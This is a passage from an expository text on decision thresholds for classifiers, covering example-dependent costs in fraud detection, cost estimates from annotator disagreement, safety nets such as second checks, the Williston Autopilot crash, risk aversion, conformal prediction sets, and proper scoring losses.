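Höppner, Baesens and colleagues (2020), in *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud*, use a simple version. Flagging a payment costs the bank a fixed amount for investigating it and contacting the card holder, whether or not it is fraudulent. Letting a legitimate payment through costs nothing, and letting a fraudulent one through costs the amount of the payment. This is the frost table again, with a different loss each time, so the threshold is

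p* = cost of investigating / amount of the payment

If an investigation costs €10, the threshold for a €1,000 payment is 1%, and the bank should never investigate a payment under €10. *Ensemble of Example-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Decision Trees* (2015) uses the same cost table for a dataset of 236,735 card transactions from a European processing company.

A bank that used an average cost instead would make mistakes in both directions. Suppose its average fraud is €200 and an investigation costs €10, so it investigates any payment with more than a 5% chance of fraud. It would let through a €1,000 payment with a 3% chance of fraud, saving €10 but losing €30 on average. It would also spend €10 investigating a €50 payment with a 10% chance of fraud, where the average loss is only €5.

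Error counts can be just as misleading when the bank compares two detectors. Suppose criminals make nine fraudulent payments of €50 and one of €5,000. The first detector catches only the nine small frauds, the second catches only the large one, and neither raises false alarms. After paying €10 for each investigation, the bank saves €360 with the first and €4,990 with the second, although the first made one error and the second made nine.

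The cost of a false alarm can vary too. Hollmen and colleagues included a fixed cost for contacting a customer unnecessarily, plus a small share of the customer's bill because an annoyed customer might take their business elsewhere. In their formula, a miss costs the price of the day's calls. With the values from their experiments, the threshold is about 9% for a customer who has used 10 units of air time that day and about 1% for one who has used 100.

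All these rules compare a probability with a threshold that changes from case to case, so the probabilities have to be calibrated. Höppner and colleagues stress that a score that only ranks payments by suspicion isn't enough. A bank can use such a score to decide which of two €1,000 payments to check first, but not whether to check a €1,000 payment before a more suspicious €100 one.

### Estimating costs from disagreement

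A bank knows the size of a payment before it decides what to do, but nobody has a similar figure for the harm of leaving a rude comment up on a website. Earlier work on example-dependent costs, such as a 2003 method by Zadrozny and colleagues for weighting training examples, took the costs as given. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (Kang and Mussmann, 2026) tries to estimate these costs from information that often comes with a dataset.

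For each case, let Δ be the reward for treating it as positive minus the reward for treating it as negative. The sign of Δ gives the right decision, and its size, |Δ|, is what the wrong decision costs. Kang and Mussmann define *normalized excess cost* (NEC) as

NEC = (sum of |Δ| over the classifier's errors) / (sum of |Δ| over all cases)

The numerator is the classifier's total regret compared with always making the right decision, and the denominator is the regret of a classifier that is always wrong. Random guessing therefore gives an NEC of 0.5 on average, and if every error carries the same regret, NEC is the error rate.

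When several people have labelled each case, Kang and Mussmann calculate Δ from their votes:

Δ = log[(yes votes + 1) / (no votes + 1)]

If ten annotators all find a comment toxic, Δ is about 2.40. If they split six to four, it is about 0.34. If a test set has ten comments with unanimous votes and ten with six-to-four splits, a classifier that gets one comment wrong has an error rate of 5%. Its NEC is 1.2% if the mistake was on a split vote and 8.8% if it was on a unanimous one.

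For a label that depends on a measurement, such as high blood pressure, Δ is the distance from the cut-off. For a label with a confidence rating, it is the distance from the middle of the scale. These are the results for one simple model on each task:

| Task | Source of the costs | Error rate | NEC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toxic online comments | Annotators' votes | 5.34% | 1.76% |
| Injured turkeys on barn cameras | Annotators' votes | 6.68% | 4.16% |
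| High blood pressure | Distance from 130 mmHg | 21.68% | 14.83% |
| Wild or cultivated plants | Ratings by Gemini 2.5 Pro, an AI model | 11.73% | 10.39% |

The classifier for toxic comments makes as many errors as before, but its average error has about a third of the cost of an average comment (1.76 divided by 5.34). Most of its errors are on comments that the annotators disagreed about. For the plants, the average error is nearly as costly as the average case.

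The 1.76% also depends on how one turns votes into costs. When Kang and Mussmann used a formula based on entropy, another measure of disagreement, it fell to 0.86%. The choice of formula hardly changed which methods came out ahead, except on blood pressure, where it changed the order somewhat. NEC and the error rate also ranked methods in nearly the same order, with rank correlations of about 0.95 to 0.98. So in these tests, NEC mostly changed how serious the errors looked, and rarely which method was best. (Training with the same costs brought no consistent benefit.)

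### Is disagreement a measure of harm?

Votes can measure harm if each annotator represents a group of readers and a wrong decision upsets each group equally. When the vote on a comment is six to four, leaving it up upsets six groups and removing it upsets four, so the choice matters less than it would after a unanimous vote. These assumptions seem reasonable for rudeness, which depends partly on who is reading.

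It works less well for the turkeys. Annotators may disagree about an injury because the picture is blurred, but the bird has the same wound either way. The farmer can use the vote to estimate how likely an injury is, but still has to decide how bad it would be to miss one.

Suppose the farmer loses 50 units by leaving an injured bird untreated and 1 unit by treating a healthy one, and takes a six-to-four vote to mean a 60% chance of injury. The farmer then loses an average of 30 units by leaving the bird alone and 0.4 by treating it. The farmer should treat the bird even if the vote is four to six against an injury, although NEC would count treating it as an error.

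Kang and Mussmann acknowledge that they assume a link between disagreement and importance, but argue that NEC is still more informative than the error rate as long as the cases with higher costs actually matter more. The farmer's costs don't meet even that condition. Treating a bird that all ten annotators considered healthy wastes 1 unit, while ignoring the six-to-four bird loses 29.6 units more than treating it would. Yet the vote formula makes the first mistake about seven times as costly as the second.

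The same problem shows up in their results for toxic comments. The rankings of methods by NEC and by the F2 score, which gives extra weight to finding positive cases, had a correlation of only 0.02. The less common class tended to have more disputed examples, so a method could do well on NEC while doing badly on that class.

Kang and Mussmann also warn that annotators may agree because they share a bias, and that calling disputed cases "low-cost" could excuse errors that fall on groups with few members among the annotators. They recommend choosing diverse annotators, reporting who they were, and checking whether low agreement is concentrated on particular groups. Ratings from an AI model are a poor substitute for human votes, since the costs calculated from each had a correlation of 0.09 for comments and 0.25 for turkeys.

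Vote-based NEC is therefore useful for checking whether a classifier fails on cases that people find easy. But it is a poor estimate of what those failures will cost an agent whose misses and false alarms have very different costs.

### When someone catches the mistake

The cost of an error also depends on what happens after it. Hollmen and colleagues point out that in cancer screening, a healthy patient with a false positive only needs a further examination before doctors reach the right decision, whereas a sick patient with a false negative has an untreated disease that may be fatal. The false positive costs little because the further examination corrects it. If surgeons operated on everyone with a positive result, a false positive might cost 25 units instead of 1, and the clinic's threshold would rise from 0.02 to 0.33.

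A safety net can also lower the average cost of a miss. Suppose the clinic gives a free second check to everyone it would otherwise send home, and the check catches 90% of misses before they do any harm. The other 10% still cost 50 each, so the average cost falls from 50 to 5. The threshold rises from 1/51 (about 0.02) to 1/6 (about 0.17).

The second check can reverse the clinic's decision. For a patient with a 10% chance of disease, a positive label costs 0.9 units on average. Without the second check, a negative label costs 5 units on average, so the clinic should flag the patient. With the second check, a negative label costs 0.5 units, so the clinic should leave the patient to the second check. If the second check disappears, for example because of staff shortages, and the clinic keeps the threshold it set with that check in place, each such patient costs it ten times as much on average.

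The result also depends on errors being fully reversible. If a late diagnosis still causes a loss of 10 units because the disease has had time to progress, the average loss from a miss is 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 10 = 14 units, and the threshold is only about 0.07.

The most important assumption is that the second check catches 90% of the cases *that the first test missed*. A check that finds 90% of all sick people will do this if its errors are independent of the first test's errors. Out of 100 sick people, the first test misses ten, and the second check misses one of those ten. But both may miss the same patients, such as those with very small tumours. If the second check misses exactly the ten people the first test missed, it provides no safety net, even though it still finds 90% of all sick people. If it misses five of those ten, the expected loss from a first-test miss is 25 units and the threshold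 should be about 0.04. Chan and colleagues made the same assumption when estimating the benefit of having two radiologists read each X-ray.

### The crash near Williston

On 7 May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Tesla Model S travelling at 74 mph hit the side of a semitrailer that was turning left across its path. The car went under the trailer, losing its roof, and the driver died. He was using Autopilot, a set of driver-assistance features that steer the car within its lane and control its speed. The car also had automatic emergency braking but did not brake.

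Tesla said that neither the driver nor Autopilot saw the trailer's "white side" against a bright sky, in a statement quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Thune Seeks Answers from Elon Musk on Autopilot Technology*. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, added that the radar "tunes out what looks like an overhead road sign to avoid false braking events", SiliconANGLE reported. In *Not all Mistakes are Equal*, Sensoy, Saleki and colleagues (2020) use the crash as an example of a costly misclassification and write that, according to the manufacturer, the vision system classified the truck as a bright sky. That goes further than Tesla's statement, which said only that the system hadn't noticed the trailer.

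Official investigators treated the sky as a much less important factor. *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), a report by the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, found no defect in the car. The car's emergency braking was meant to prevent rear-end collisions, and its vision system recognised targets using a large set of images of the *backs* of vehicles, so it would not recognise the side of a trailer as a target. None of the manufacturers NHTSA contacted had designed their braking systems to respond to crossing traffic.

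The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates accidents, agreed that Tesla hadn't designed the system to recognise a crossing truck. *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the NTSB's report, gives the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on the automation. It adds that Autopilot's design contributed by letting the car driver disengage from driving for long periods. The sun was high and behind the car, and a witness said that glare was not a problem. This doesn't disprove Tesla's account, because a white trailer can be hard to see against a bright sky even without glare, but the NTSB's finding doesn't depend on that account.

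According to NHTSA, Tesla's braking system would activate only if the camera and the radar agreed, and manufacturers designed their software to avoid braking for no reason. Requiring agreement reduces false alarms, but a miss by either sensor is enough to keep the car from braking. The sensors couldn't act as a safety net for each other's misses, so that role fell to the driver.

NHTSA estimated that he could have seen the truck for at least seven seconds. An attentive driver could have braked, and the system's miss would have done little harm. But his attention depended partly on the system he was supposed to check. During the 37 minutes he used Autopilot on that trip, it detected his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds. A month earlier, he had credited it with preventing a collision, according to WRAL TechWire. The NTSB cites research showing people are generally bad at monitoring automation,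 so a driver may be least ready to step in when a system has worked well for a long time.

The NTSB recommended that manufacturers stop drivers from using such systems in conditions the systems weren't designed for. Tesla's manual said that the steering feature was for highways and limited-access roads, where traffic enters and leaves by ramps, but the car let its driver use it on a road with crossing traffic. If the system worked only on limited-access roads, it would very rarely encounter crossing trucks, so its inability to recognise them would seldom matter. In March 2019, after the Williston crash, another Tesla using partial automation drove under a semitrailer in Delray Beach, Florida, as the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* describes.

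The car near Williston had the same blind spot for its whole journey. On an empty stretch of road, the blind spot did no harm, because the right action was to keep driving whether or not the car could recognise the side of a trailer. Failing to see a white trailer parked in a field beside the road would also have been harmless. The blind spot became fatal only when a truck was in the way and nobody was watching the road.

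## Different tolerance for risk

The thresholds so far are based on expected cost, under which two losses of 500 are exactly as bad as one loss of 1,000. But an agent that can easily recover from two small losses may not recover from the large one. Two agents with the same forecast and the same monetary costs can therefore need different thresholds because one has smaller reserves.

### Same costs, different wealth

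Economists describe this with *utility*, a number for how good an outcome is for an agent. An agent that maximises *expected utility* calculates it the same way as expected cost and takes the action with the highest value. If utility rises in a straight line with money, this is the same as minimising expected cost, and the agent is *risk-neutral*. For most people, though, an extra 100 matters less the more they already have, so their utility curve flattens as wealth grows. Such a curve is *concave*, and an agent with one is *risk-averse*, meaning that it prefers a certain sum to a gamble that pays the same sum on average.

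In the cost-loss model, protection costs C and an unprotected event costs L. If the agent has wealth W and utility function U, it should protect when the probability of the event is above

p* = [U(W) − U(W − C)] / [U(W) − U(W − L)]

This is C/L again, with lost utility in place of lost money. Suppose that protection costs 100, an unprotected event costs 1,000, and utility is the natural logarithm of wealth, a common choice of concave function. Then

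p* = ln[W/(W − 100)] / ln[W/(W − 1,000)]

| Wealth | Share of wealth lost in an unprotected event | Decision threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 1% | 0.100 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 0.095 |
| 2,000 | 50% | 0.074 |
| 1,100 | 91% | 0.040 |
| 1,010 | 99% | 0.023 |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 0.015 |

Suppose protection costs 100 and prevents a loss of 1,000. A risk-neutral agent should protect itself when the probability of the event exceeds 10%, whatever its wealth. For an agent whose utility is the logarithm of its wealth, the threshold depends on how much it has. If a forecast gives the event a probability of 6%, such an agent with 100,000 should ignore the warning, because the expected loss is only 60 and protection costs 100. One with 1,100 should protect itself. Paying 100 lowers the logarithm of its wealth by 0.095, while losing 1,000 would lower it by 2.40, about 25 times as much, so protection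 is worthwhile at any probability above about 4%.

With logarithmic utility, the threshold falls towards zero as the loss approaches the agent's total wealth. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so choosing this function means assuming that losing everything is infinitely bad. Under that assumption, an agent with exactly 1,000 should pay 100 to avoid any chance of the event, however small. The square root is also concave but is finite at zero, so an agent with 1,000 and square-root utility has a threshold of about 0.05.

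Richardson describes a way to find a person's utilities without choosing a formula. The best outcome (no event and no expense) gets a utility of 1, and the worst (the full loss) gets 0. The person chooses between paying for protection and going unprotected, at different probabilities of the event, until they have no preference. The probability at which this happens is their threshold, and the utility of paying for protection is 1 minus the threshold. In the example, this utility is 0.90 for the richer agent and 0.96 for the poorer one. The person doesn't have to put a price on anything, which helps when the loss is a ruined holiday or an injury. Richardson thinks most users are probably risk-averse, and so would act at lower probabilities than their cost-loss ratios suggest.

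A threshold found in this way includes the person's dislike of risk. If the 1,000 units for eating a poisonous mushroom already include the forager's dread of liver failure, applying a concave function to them would count that dread twice. For the same reason, the campers who would leave at a low probability of dangerous winds may have had more to lose than the others, or may have disliked gambling more.

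### Why an average can mislead

The common argument for using expected cost, that good and bad luck even out over many decisions, holds only for an agent that survives to make the later decisions.

Suppose a merchant stakes everything he owns on each voyage that a classifier labels safe. The label is right 99% of the time, and the voyage earns him 5%. Otherwise, the ship sinks and he loses everything. His wealth grows by almost 4% per voyage on average, so a risk-neutral merchant should keep sailing. After 100 voyages, the average wealth of many such merchants is 48 times what they started with, but 63% of them have nothing and the rest have about 132 times their starting wealth. After 500 voyages, the average is far higher, but fewer than one merchant in 100 has any money.

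The average here is taken across merchants, and no single merchant receives it. A merchant with logarithmic utility would stake 79% of his wealth each time, never all of it. Over 100 voyages in which one ship sinks, he ends up with nearly ten times what he started with. When each result multiplies an agent's wealth, maximising the expected logarithm also gives the fastest long-run growth, which is a reason to use the logarithm regardless of how the merchant feels about money.

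Expected cost remains a good guide when each loss is small compared with the agent's wealth and the losses are independent, as they roughly are for a bank that checks thousands of card payments a day. For an agent with less money, a loss can change even the threshold. If an agent with 2,100 loses 1,000, its threshold drops from 0.075 to 0.040, so it should be more careful with the next forecast than it was with the last. Richardson's formulas for the value of a forecast also work with utilities, but only if the utilities don't change over time, so they don't apply to this agent.

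### When acting is the gamble

In the cost-loss model, risk aversion always lowers the threshold, because protection has a known cost and only going unprotected is a gamble. In many other decisions, acting on a positive label is also a gamble. Hupman (2022) derived the best cut-offs for a classifier that informs a choice between two actions in *Cutoff Threshold Decisions for Classification Algorithms with Risk Aversion*, and found that the risk-averse cut-off can be higher or lower than the risk-neutral one.

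Risk aversion can raise an agent's threshold, as it does for the toxin laboratory. Each false positive costs the laboratory 20 units and each miss costs 1, so its risk-neutral threshold for buying is 0.952. If it owns only 25 units and has logarithmic utility, the threshold rises to 0.975. This happens because risk aversion gives more weight to the larger loss, which for the laboratory is the loss from a false positive.

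Hupman also found that the risk-averse cut-off depends on the share of positive cases and the ratio of the costs, but not on the magnitude of the costs. That can't hold for every utility function. In the wealth example, dividing both costs by ten raises the threshold of the agent with 1,100 from 0.040 to 0.096, because both losses are then small relative to its wealth. According to Hupman, a designer who misjudges an agent's attitude to risk causes a proportionally larger loss when the classifier has a lower specificity, the share of negative cases that it labels correctly.

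### Guarantees instead of averages

Some agents would rather have a guarantee than a good average. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, studied an agent that picks a risk level α, such as 5%, and judges each action by the utility it will reach or exceed with a probability of at least 95%. In finance, this quantity is called *value at risk*. One of their experiments used chest X-rays and this table of utilities:

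| True condition | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | Additional testing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Pneumonia | 0 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| COVID-19 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Lung opacity | 1 | 4 | 4 | 10 |

Suppose a patient has a 90% chance of being healthy and a 10% chance of having COVID-19. Doing nothing has an expected utility of 9, and additional testing has 4.4, so a risk-neutral doctor would do nothing. A doctor who wants the highest utility that is at least 95% certain would order the tests, because testing always yields at least 4, while doing nothing has a 10% chance of yielding 0.

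The second doctor can reach this decision from a *prediction set*, without the probabilities. A prediction set is a list of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability, and for this patient the 95% set is "normal or COVID-19". If she follows the *max-min rule*, which picks the action with the best worst-case result across the labels in the set, she orders the tests.

Kiyani and colleagues proved that this works in general. Let v be the highest value at risk that any action has. The set contains every label for which the action with that value at risk gives at least v. By the definition of value at risk, this set contains the true label with a probability of at least 95%, and the action's worst result within it is at least v. No other 95% set can guarantee more than v, because an action that achieved this would have a higher value at risk than the best one. So an agent with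 this aim does as well with a well-chosen set as with the full probabilities. A risk-neutral agent does need the probabilities, as Simeone (2026) explains in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*. "Normal or COVID-19" could mean 90% and 10% or 50% and 50%, and the risk-neutral doctor would act differently in each case.

The best set depends on the agent's table of utilities, so two agents may need different sets from the same classifier. Earlier work showed that the same suitably calibrated forecasts can serve many risk-neutral agents with different utilities. Kiyani and colleagues leave open whether this is also possible for risk-averse agents.

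Nobody knows the true probabilities for a real patient, so the researchers use *conformal prediction*. This method takes labelled cases that the model did not see in training and enlarges the sets until they contain the true label in about 95% of those cases. If new cases come from the same source, their sets will also contain the true label at least 95% of the time. This holds even for a poor model, though its sets will be larger. But the guarantee is an average over all patients, so the sets can miss the true label more often for some kinds of patient than for others. The researchers' method, Risk-Averse Calibration, looks for the sets that give the highest guaranteed utility on average while meeting the 95% requirement.

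Risk-Averse Calibration was compared with a policy that calibrates the same model's probabilities and then maximises expected utility. That policy had the highest average utility, but it chose no action for more than 60% of patients with COVID-19. Risk-Averse Calibration with α at 2% reduced this share to below 10%, and average utility fell by less than 5%. In a second experiment, an algorithm decided which films to recommend. The utility of a recommendation was the user's rating, from 1 to 5, minus 3, and the utility of no recommendation was 0. With α at 5%, the method cut recommendations of films rated 1 or 2 by 75%, and average utility fell by 15%.

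The 60% figure, which looks bad for expected utility, is probably due largely to the values in the table. If a patient is either healthy or has COVID-19, doing nothing has the highest expected utility until the chance of COVID-19 is above 43%, because testing a healthy patient lowers utility by 6, and doing nothing for a patient with COVID-19 lowers it by only 8 compared with testing. A hospital that considered an untreated patient a disaster should have entered a number far below 0 for that outcome. The policy that maximises expected utility would then also have ordered more tests.

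### What a 95% guarantee leaves out

Value at risk ignores how bad the remaining 5% of outcomes are. Suppose the forager demands a 95% guarantee of a safe meal and finds a mushroom with a 4% chance of being poisonous. His rule lets him eat it, because the mushroom is safe with a probability of 96%. But the expected loss from eating it is 40 units, for a meal worth 1, so a rule meant to make him cautious allows a risk that a risk-neutral forager would refuse.

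Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, address this by adding a penalty for what might happen outside the set. They score each action by

worst loss inside the set + α × (worst loss outside the set − worst loss inside it)

and leave out the second term if the worst loss outside is the smaller of the two. This is the highest expected loss that is possible if the set contains the true label with a probability of at least 1 − α. The agent in their model is therefore risk-neutral about losses, but it assumes the worst about any probability that it doesn't know.

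A repeat of the X-ray experiment turned the utilities into losses and then multiplied the losses for severe mistakes by ten, so that doing nothing for a patient with COVID-19 had a loss of 100 instead of 10. Suppose α is 10% and a patient's set contains only "normal". The max-min rule uses only the labels in the set, so it selects "no action", with a loss of 0. Under the new rule, "no action" scores 0.1 × 100 = 10 and "additional testing" scores 6, its loss for a healthy patient, so the patient gets tested. With the original losses, "no action" would score 1 and the two rules would agree.

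With the original losses, the new method made fewer critical mistakes than Risk-Averse Calibration but had slightly higher average losses. With the tenfold losses, Risk-Averse Calibration did much worse as α grew, while the new method stayed stable and almost eliminated critical mistakes. Its average loss was still slightly higher than that of the policy that maximises expected utility. An agent that trusts its probabilities and has entered its real losses may gain little from a prediction set except protection against the model being wrong.

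An average guarantee can also be met when one action is dangerous. Suppose a hospital sends 900 patients home, of whom 9 do badly, and operates on 100, of whom 30 do badly. Overall, 3.9% of patients do badly, which satisfies a 95% guarantee, but the rate for surgery is 30%. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) requires the guarantee to hold separately for the patients who receive each action. This is difficult because the sets determine which action each patient receives, so changing the sets also changes the groups.

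On the same X-rays, with α at 5%, only their method met the target for every action. It also made fewer critical mistakes than the others, though its guaranteed utility was slightly lower than that of Risk-Averse Calibration. It chose quarantine for 2.72% of patients, while the other methods never chose it. The prediction sets grew only slightly, from an average of 3.25 labels to 3.37, but there are just four labels, so a doctor would learn very little about the diagnosis from them.

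All these methods assume that the action doesn't affect the label. That is reasonable for a diagnosis, which doesn't depend on what the doctor does next, but often wrong for a later outcome, such as whether the patient recovers. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) extends the approach to such cases by building a separate prediction set for the outcomes that would follow each action.

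### The price of guarding against the worst

A smaller α adds rarer dangers to the set. As α goes to zero, Simeone notes, the agent's objective concentrates on the worst outcomes, until the agent guards against every possible outcome. With all four conditions in the set, the worst utility is 0 for no action, 2 for antibiotics or quarantine, and 4 for additional testing. The hospital would therefore order additional testing for everyone it X-rayed, and each healthy patient would have a utility of 4 instead of 10. The film service would recommend nothing, because any film might deserve a rating of 1.

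If the agents in the wealth example followed the same policy, they would spend money on false alarms. Suppose an agent receives 1,000 warnings, each with a 1% chance of being right. Protecting every time costs 100,000 and prevents ten losses worth 10,000 in total. Even the agent with 1,100 should ignore a 1% warning, since its threshold is 4%. An agent should pay for protection at those odds only if the loss would leave it with almost nothing or if it dislikes risk much more strongly.

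Precautions can also have terrible worst cases. A patient can die from an unnecessary operation or from an untreated tumour. If death is the worst result of both actions, the max-min rule favours neither, even if death is a thousand times more likely with one than with the other, so the doctor has to go back to the probabilities. Guarding against the worst case makes more sense when precautions are harmless and take few resources, or when nobody can even roughly estimate the probabilities.

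### Letting someone else take the risk

An agent that can't afford a loss can pay a richer agent to bear it, instead of acting on every warning. With a 6% chance of losing 1,000, the agent with 1,100 should be willing to pay up to 147 for full insurance, although its expected loss is only 60. The agent with 100,000 should be willing to sell that insurance for a little over 60. If they agree on 75, the poorer agent has 1,025 for certain, compared with 1,000 if it pays for protection, and the richer one makes 15 on average.

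In his book *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science*, the physicist E. T. Jaynes argued that people with similar loss functions come into conflict because they want the same things, while people with different loss functions can make such deals because each has something the other values more.

Jaynes's rule needs some qualification. The two agents here have the same utility function, the logarithm of their own wealth, yet they can trade because their wealth differs. The rule also assumes that people care only about their own situation. Two people who both want a disease wiped out have very similar loss functions and no reason to fight, since either one's success is good for both. Jaynes was writing about human society, where people often compete for the same food, money or status, so he may have been right about many of the cases he had in mind.

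Insurance changes the cost of a classifier's errors, and so changes the agent's threshold for acting. A fully insured agent loses nothing from a miss, so it has no reason to pay 100 for protection even when the event is almost certain. An agent that bears the first 200 of any loss has a threshold of about 0.47, up from 0.04 without insurance. The insurer, who pays the other 800, would like the agent to act at a much lower probability. Insurers therefore often make precautions a condition of the policy, or charge less to customers who take them.

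Some losses, such as the forager's death, can't be passed on to an insurer, which can only compensate his family. Insurance also works best when losses are independent, and a shared classifier can make them happen together. Suppose the agent with 100,000 insures 100 clients for 75 each. If their 6% risks are independent, it collects 7,500 and pays out about 6,000. If all 100 clients rely on the same classifier, and there is a 6% chance that it misses a storm that hits them all, the insurer still pays 6,000 on average, but it has a 94% chance of paying nothing and a 6% chance of paying 100,000, nearly everything it has.

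## What a single training loss assumes about its users

The agents so far have taken a classifier as given and chosen how to act on its output. A learning algorithm trains that classifier by adjusting a model to make one quantity, the *training objective* or *loss*, as small as possible. The loss adds up all the model's mistakes, so whoever trains the classifier has to choose how much weight each mistake gets, and the weights suit some agents better than others.

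The error rate gives every mistake the same weight. That suits the photographer and anyone else with a decision threshold of 0.5. For other agents, it can favor the worse classifier, and *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (Lombardo, Casoli and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. Of 100 cases, 20 are positive, and a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm. A classifier that labels everything negative is right 80% of the time. A second classifier finds 15 of the positive cases but raises 30 false alarms, so it is right 65% of the time. If a false alarm costs 1, the first classifier costs its user 180 and the second costs 75.

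Few algorithms minimise the error rate directly, because a small change to a model usually changes no labels and so leaves the error rate the same, with no indication of which direction would reduce it. Most minimise a smoother loss instead, such as *cross-entropy* (also known as log loss) or the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. Each of these losses is a weighted sum of the costs of many agents with different thresholds, even though neither formula contains any costs. This follows from a theorem in Schervish's *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (1989), which covers a whole family of losses.

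### Adding up agents

Suppose a model gives a mushroom a probability q of being poisonous. If the mushroom is poisonous, the cross-entropy is −ln q and the Brier score is (1 − q)². If it is edible, the losses are −ln(1 − q) and q². Both losses are *proper*, which means their expected value is lowest when the model reports the true probability.

Some plausible losses aren't proper, such as the absolute difference between forecast and outcome. Suppose 30% of mushrooms of some kind are poisonous, and q is the forecast probability that one is poisonous. The expected absolute difference is 0.3(1 − q) + 0.7q, or 0.3 + 0.4q. This is lowest at q = 0, so a model trained on this loss would give these mushrooms a 0% chance of being poisonous.

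We can find the costs implicit in a proper loss by considering an agent with threshold c and scaling its two costs to add up to 1. A false alarm then costs c and a miss costs 1 − c. The agent treats the mushroom as poisonous when q is above c.

If the mushroom is edible, every agent with a threshold below q raises a false alarm and pays its own c. If it is poisonous, every agent with a threshold above q misses it and pays 1 − c. Now give the agents at each threshold a weight, w(c), and add up what they all pay:

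loss on an edible mushroom = ∫ c × w(c) dc, from 0 to q

loss on a poisonous mushroom = ∫ (1 − c) × w(c) dc, from q to 1

With a constant weight of 2, the integrals are q² and (1 − q)², which is the Brier score. With a weight of 1/[c(1 − c)], one factor cancels in each integral, leaving ∫ 1/(1 − c) dc = −ln(1 − q) and ∫ 1/c dc = −ln q, which is cross-entropy. (Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, list the Brier score's weight as 1, although their own formulas give 2. Doubling every weight never changes which model comes out ahead.)

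If a mushroom forecast to have a 3% chance of being poisonous turns out to be poisonous, everyone with a threshold above 3% has made a mistake. Their weighted losses add up to 0.94 under the Brier score and 3.51 under cross-entropy.

Any weighted sum of this kind is a proper loss, because no agent can do better on average than by acting on the true probability. Schervish proved the converse, that essentially every proper loss is such a sum. For smooth losses, the proof takes a few lines, and *Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results* (2024) gives an accessible version. Write L₁(q) for the loss on a poisonous mushroom and L₀(q) for the loss on an edible one. If the true probability is p, the expected loss is

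p × L₁(q) + (1 − p) × L₀(q)

A proper loss makes this lowest at q = p, so its slope there is zero:

p × L₁′(p) + (1 − p) × L₀′(p) = 0

Rearranging gives L₀′(p)/p = −L₁′(p)/(1 − p). If the weight w(p) is this common value, L₀ rises at the rate p × w(p) and L₁ falls at the rate (1 − p) × w(p). Integrating these rates gives the two sums above. w(p) is never negative, because raising p for an edible mushroom can't reduce a proper loss.

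### The implied population

So every proper loss implies a population of users. *Likelihood-ratio calibration using prior-weighted proper scoring rules* (2013) similarly describes the weights as a mixture of applications, in which a single spike represents a single application. The error rate has one spike, at 0.5. The table below shows how much weight three other losses give to agents in different ranges. Buja and colleagues use "boosting loss" to mean the loss implicit in boosting, which combines many simple models into one.

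| Threshold | Cost ratio | Brier score | Cross-entropy | Boosting loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 9 to 1 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 99 to 9 | 0.18 | 2.4 | 7.2 |
| 0.001 to 0.01 | 999 to 99 | 0.018 | 2.3 | 21.7 |

The weights can be compared only within a column. The Brier score gives agents in the top row 44 times as much weight as those in the bottom row, cross-entropy gives the two groups about the same weight, and boosting loss gives the bottom row eight times as much as the top. The weights are symmetrical, so agents with thresholds near 1, like the toxin laboratory, get the same weight as agents with thresholds equally close to 0.

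A weight depends on the size of users' costs as well as the number of users. The forager's costs of 1 and 1,000 add up to 1,001, and the photographer's add up to 2. If their units are comparable, a loss that represents one of each should give the forager about 500 times the photographer's weight. Cross-entropy's weights add up to infinity, so they can't represent any finite group of users.

The weights affect training only if the model can't match the true probability of every case, because a model that could would minimise every proper loss at once. Buja and colleagues expect the choice of loss to matter most for simple models, such as linear ones, which often can't fit the probabilities everywhere. Such a model might separate mushrooms above and below 1% quite well, or those above and below 50%, but need different settings for each. They warn that cross-entropy, which puts heavy weight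 on both extremes, can lead to a model that classifies badly at both.

### Classifiers A and B

In an invented example, a user must choose between two classifiers tested on the same 1,000 mushrooms, 100 of them poisonous. Classifier A misses 40 poisonous mushrooms and raises 18 false alarms. Classifier B misses only 5 but raises 180. A is right 94.2% of the time and B 81.5%.

| | Cost ratio | A | B | Treat all as poisonous | Treat all as edible |
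| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toxin laboratory | 0.05 | 400 | 3,605 | 18,000 | 100 |
| Photographer | 1 | 58 | 185 | 900 | 100 |
| Agent with the FungiCLEF poison costs | 100 | 4,018 | 680 | 900 | 10,000 |
| Forager | 1,000 | 40,018 | 5,180 | 900 | 100,000 |

The photographer's total loss is less than a third as large with A as with B, while the forager's is almost eight times as large. If a false alarm has a loss of 1 and a miss has a loss of r, the total is 40r + 18 for A and 5r + 180 for B. These are equal when 35r = 162, so A is better when r is below about 4.6 and B is better when r is above it.

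The forager's best option, though, is to ignore both classifiers and leave every mushroom, which costs him 900. The laboratory's best option is to buy nothing. Of the four options, A is best for cost ratios between 0.3 and 4.6, and B is best for ratios between 4.6 and 144. The FungiCLEF competition's penalties of 100 and 1 give a ratio of 100, which falls in B's range.

Different proper losses also rank A and B in different orders. To calculate these losses, suppose each label comes with the true frequency of poisonous mushrooms among those given that label. Of the mushrooms A labels poisonous, 77% are poisonous, and of those it labels edible, 4.3% are poisonous. For B, the figures are 35% and 0.7%.

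| Loss (lower is better) | A | B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error rate at a threshold of 0.5 | 0.058 | 0.100 |
| Brier score | 0.052 | 0.067 |
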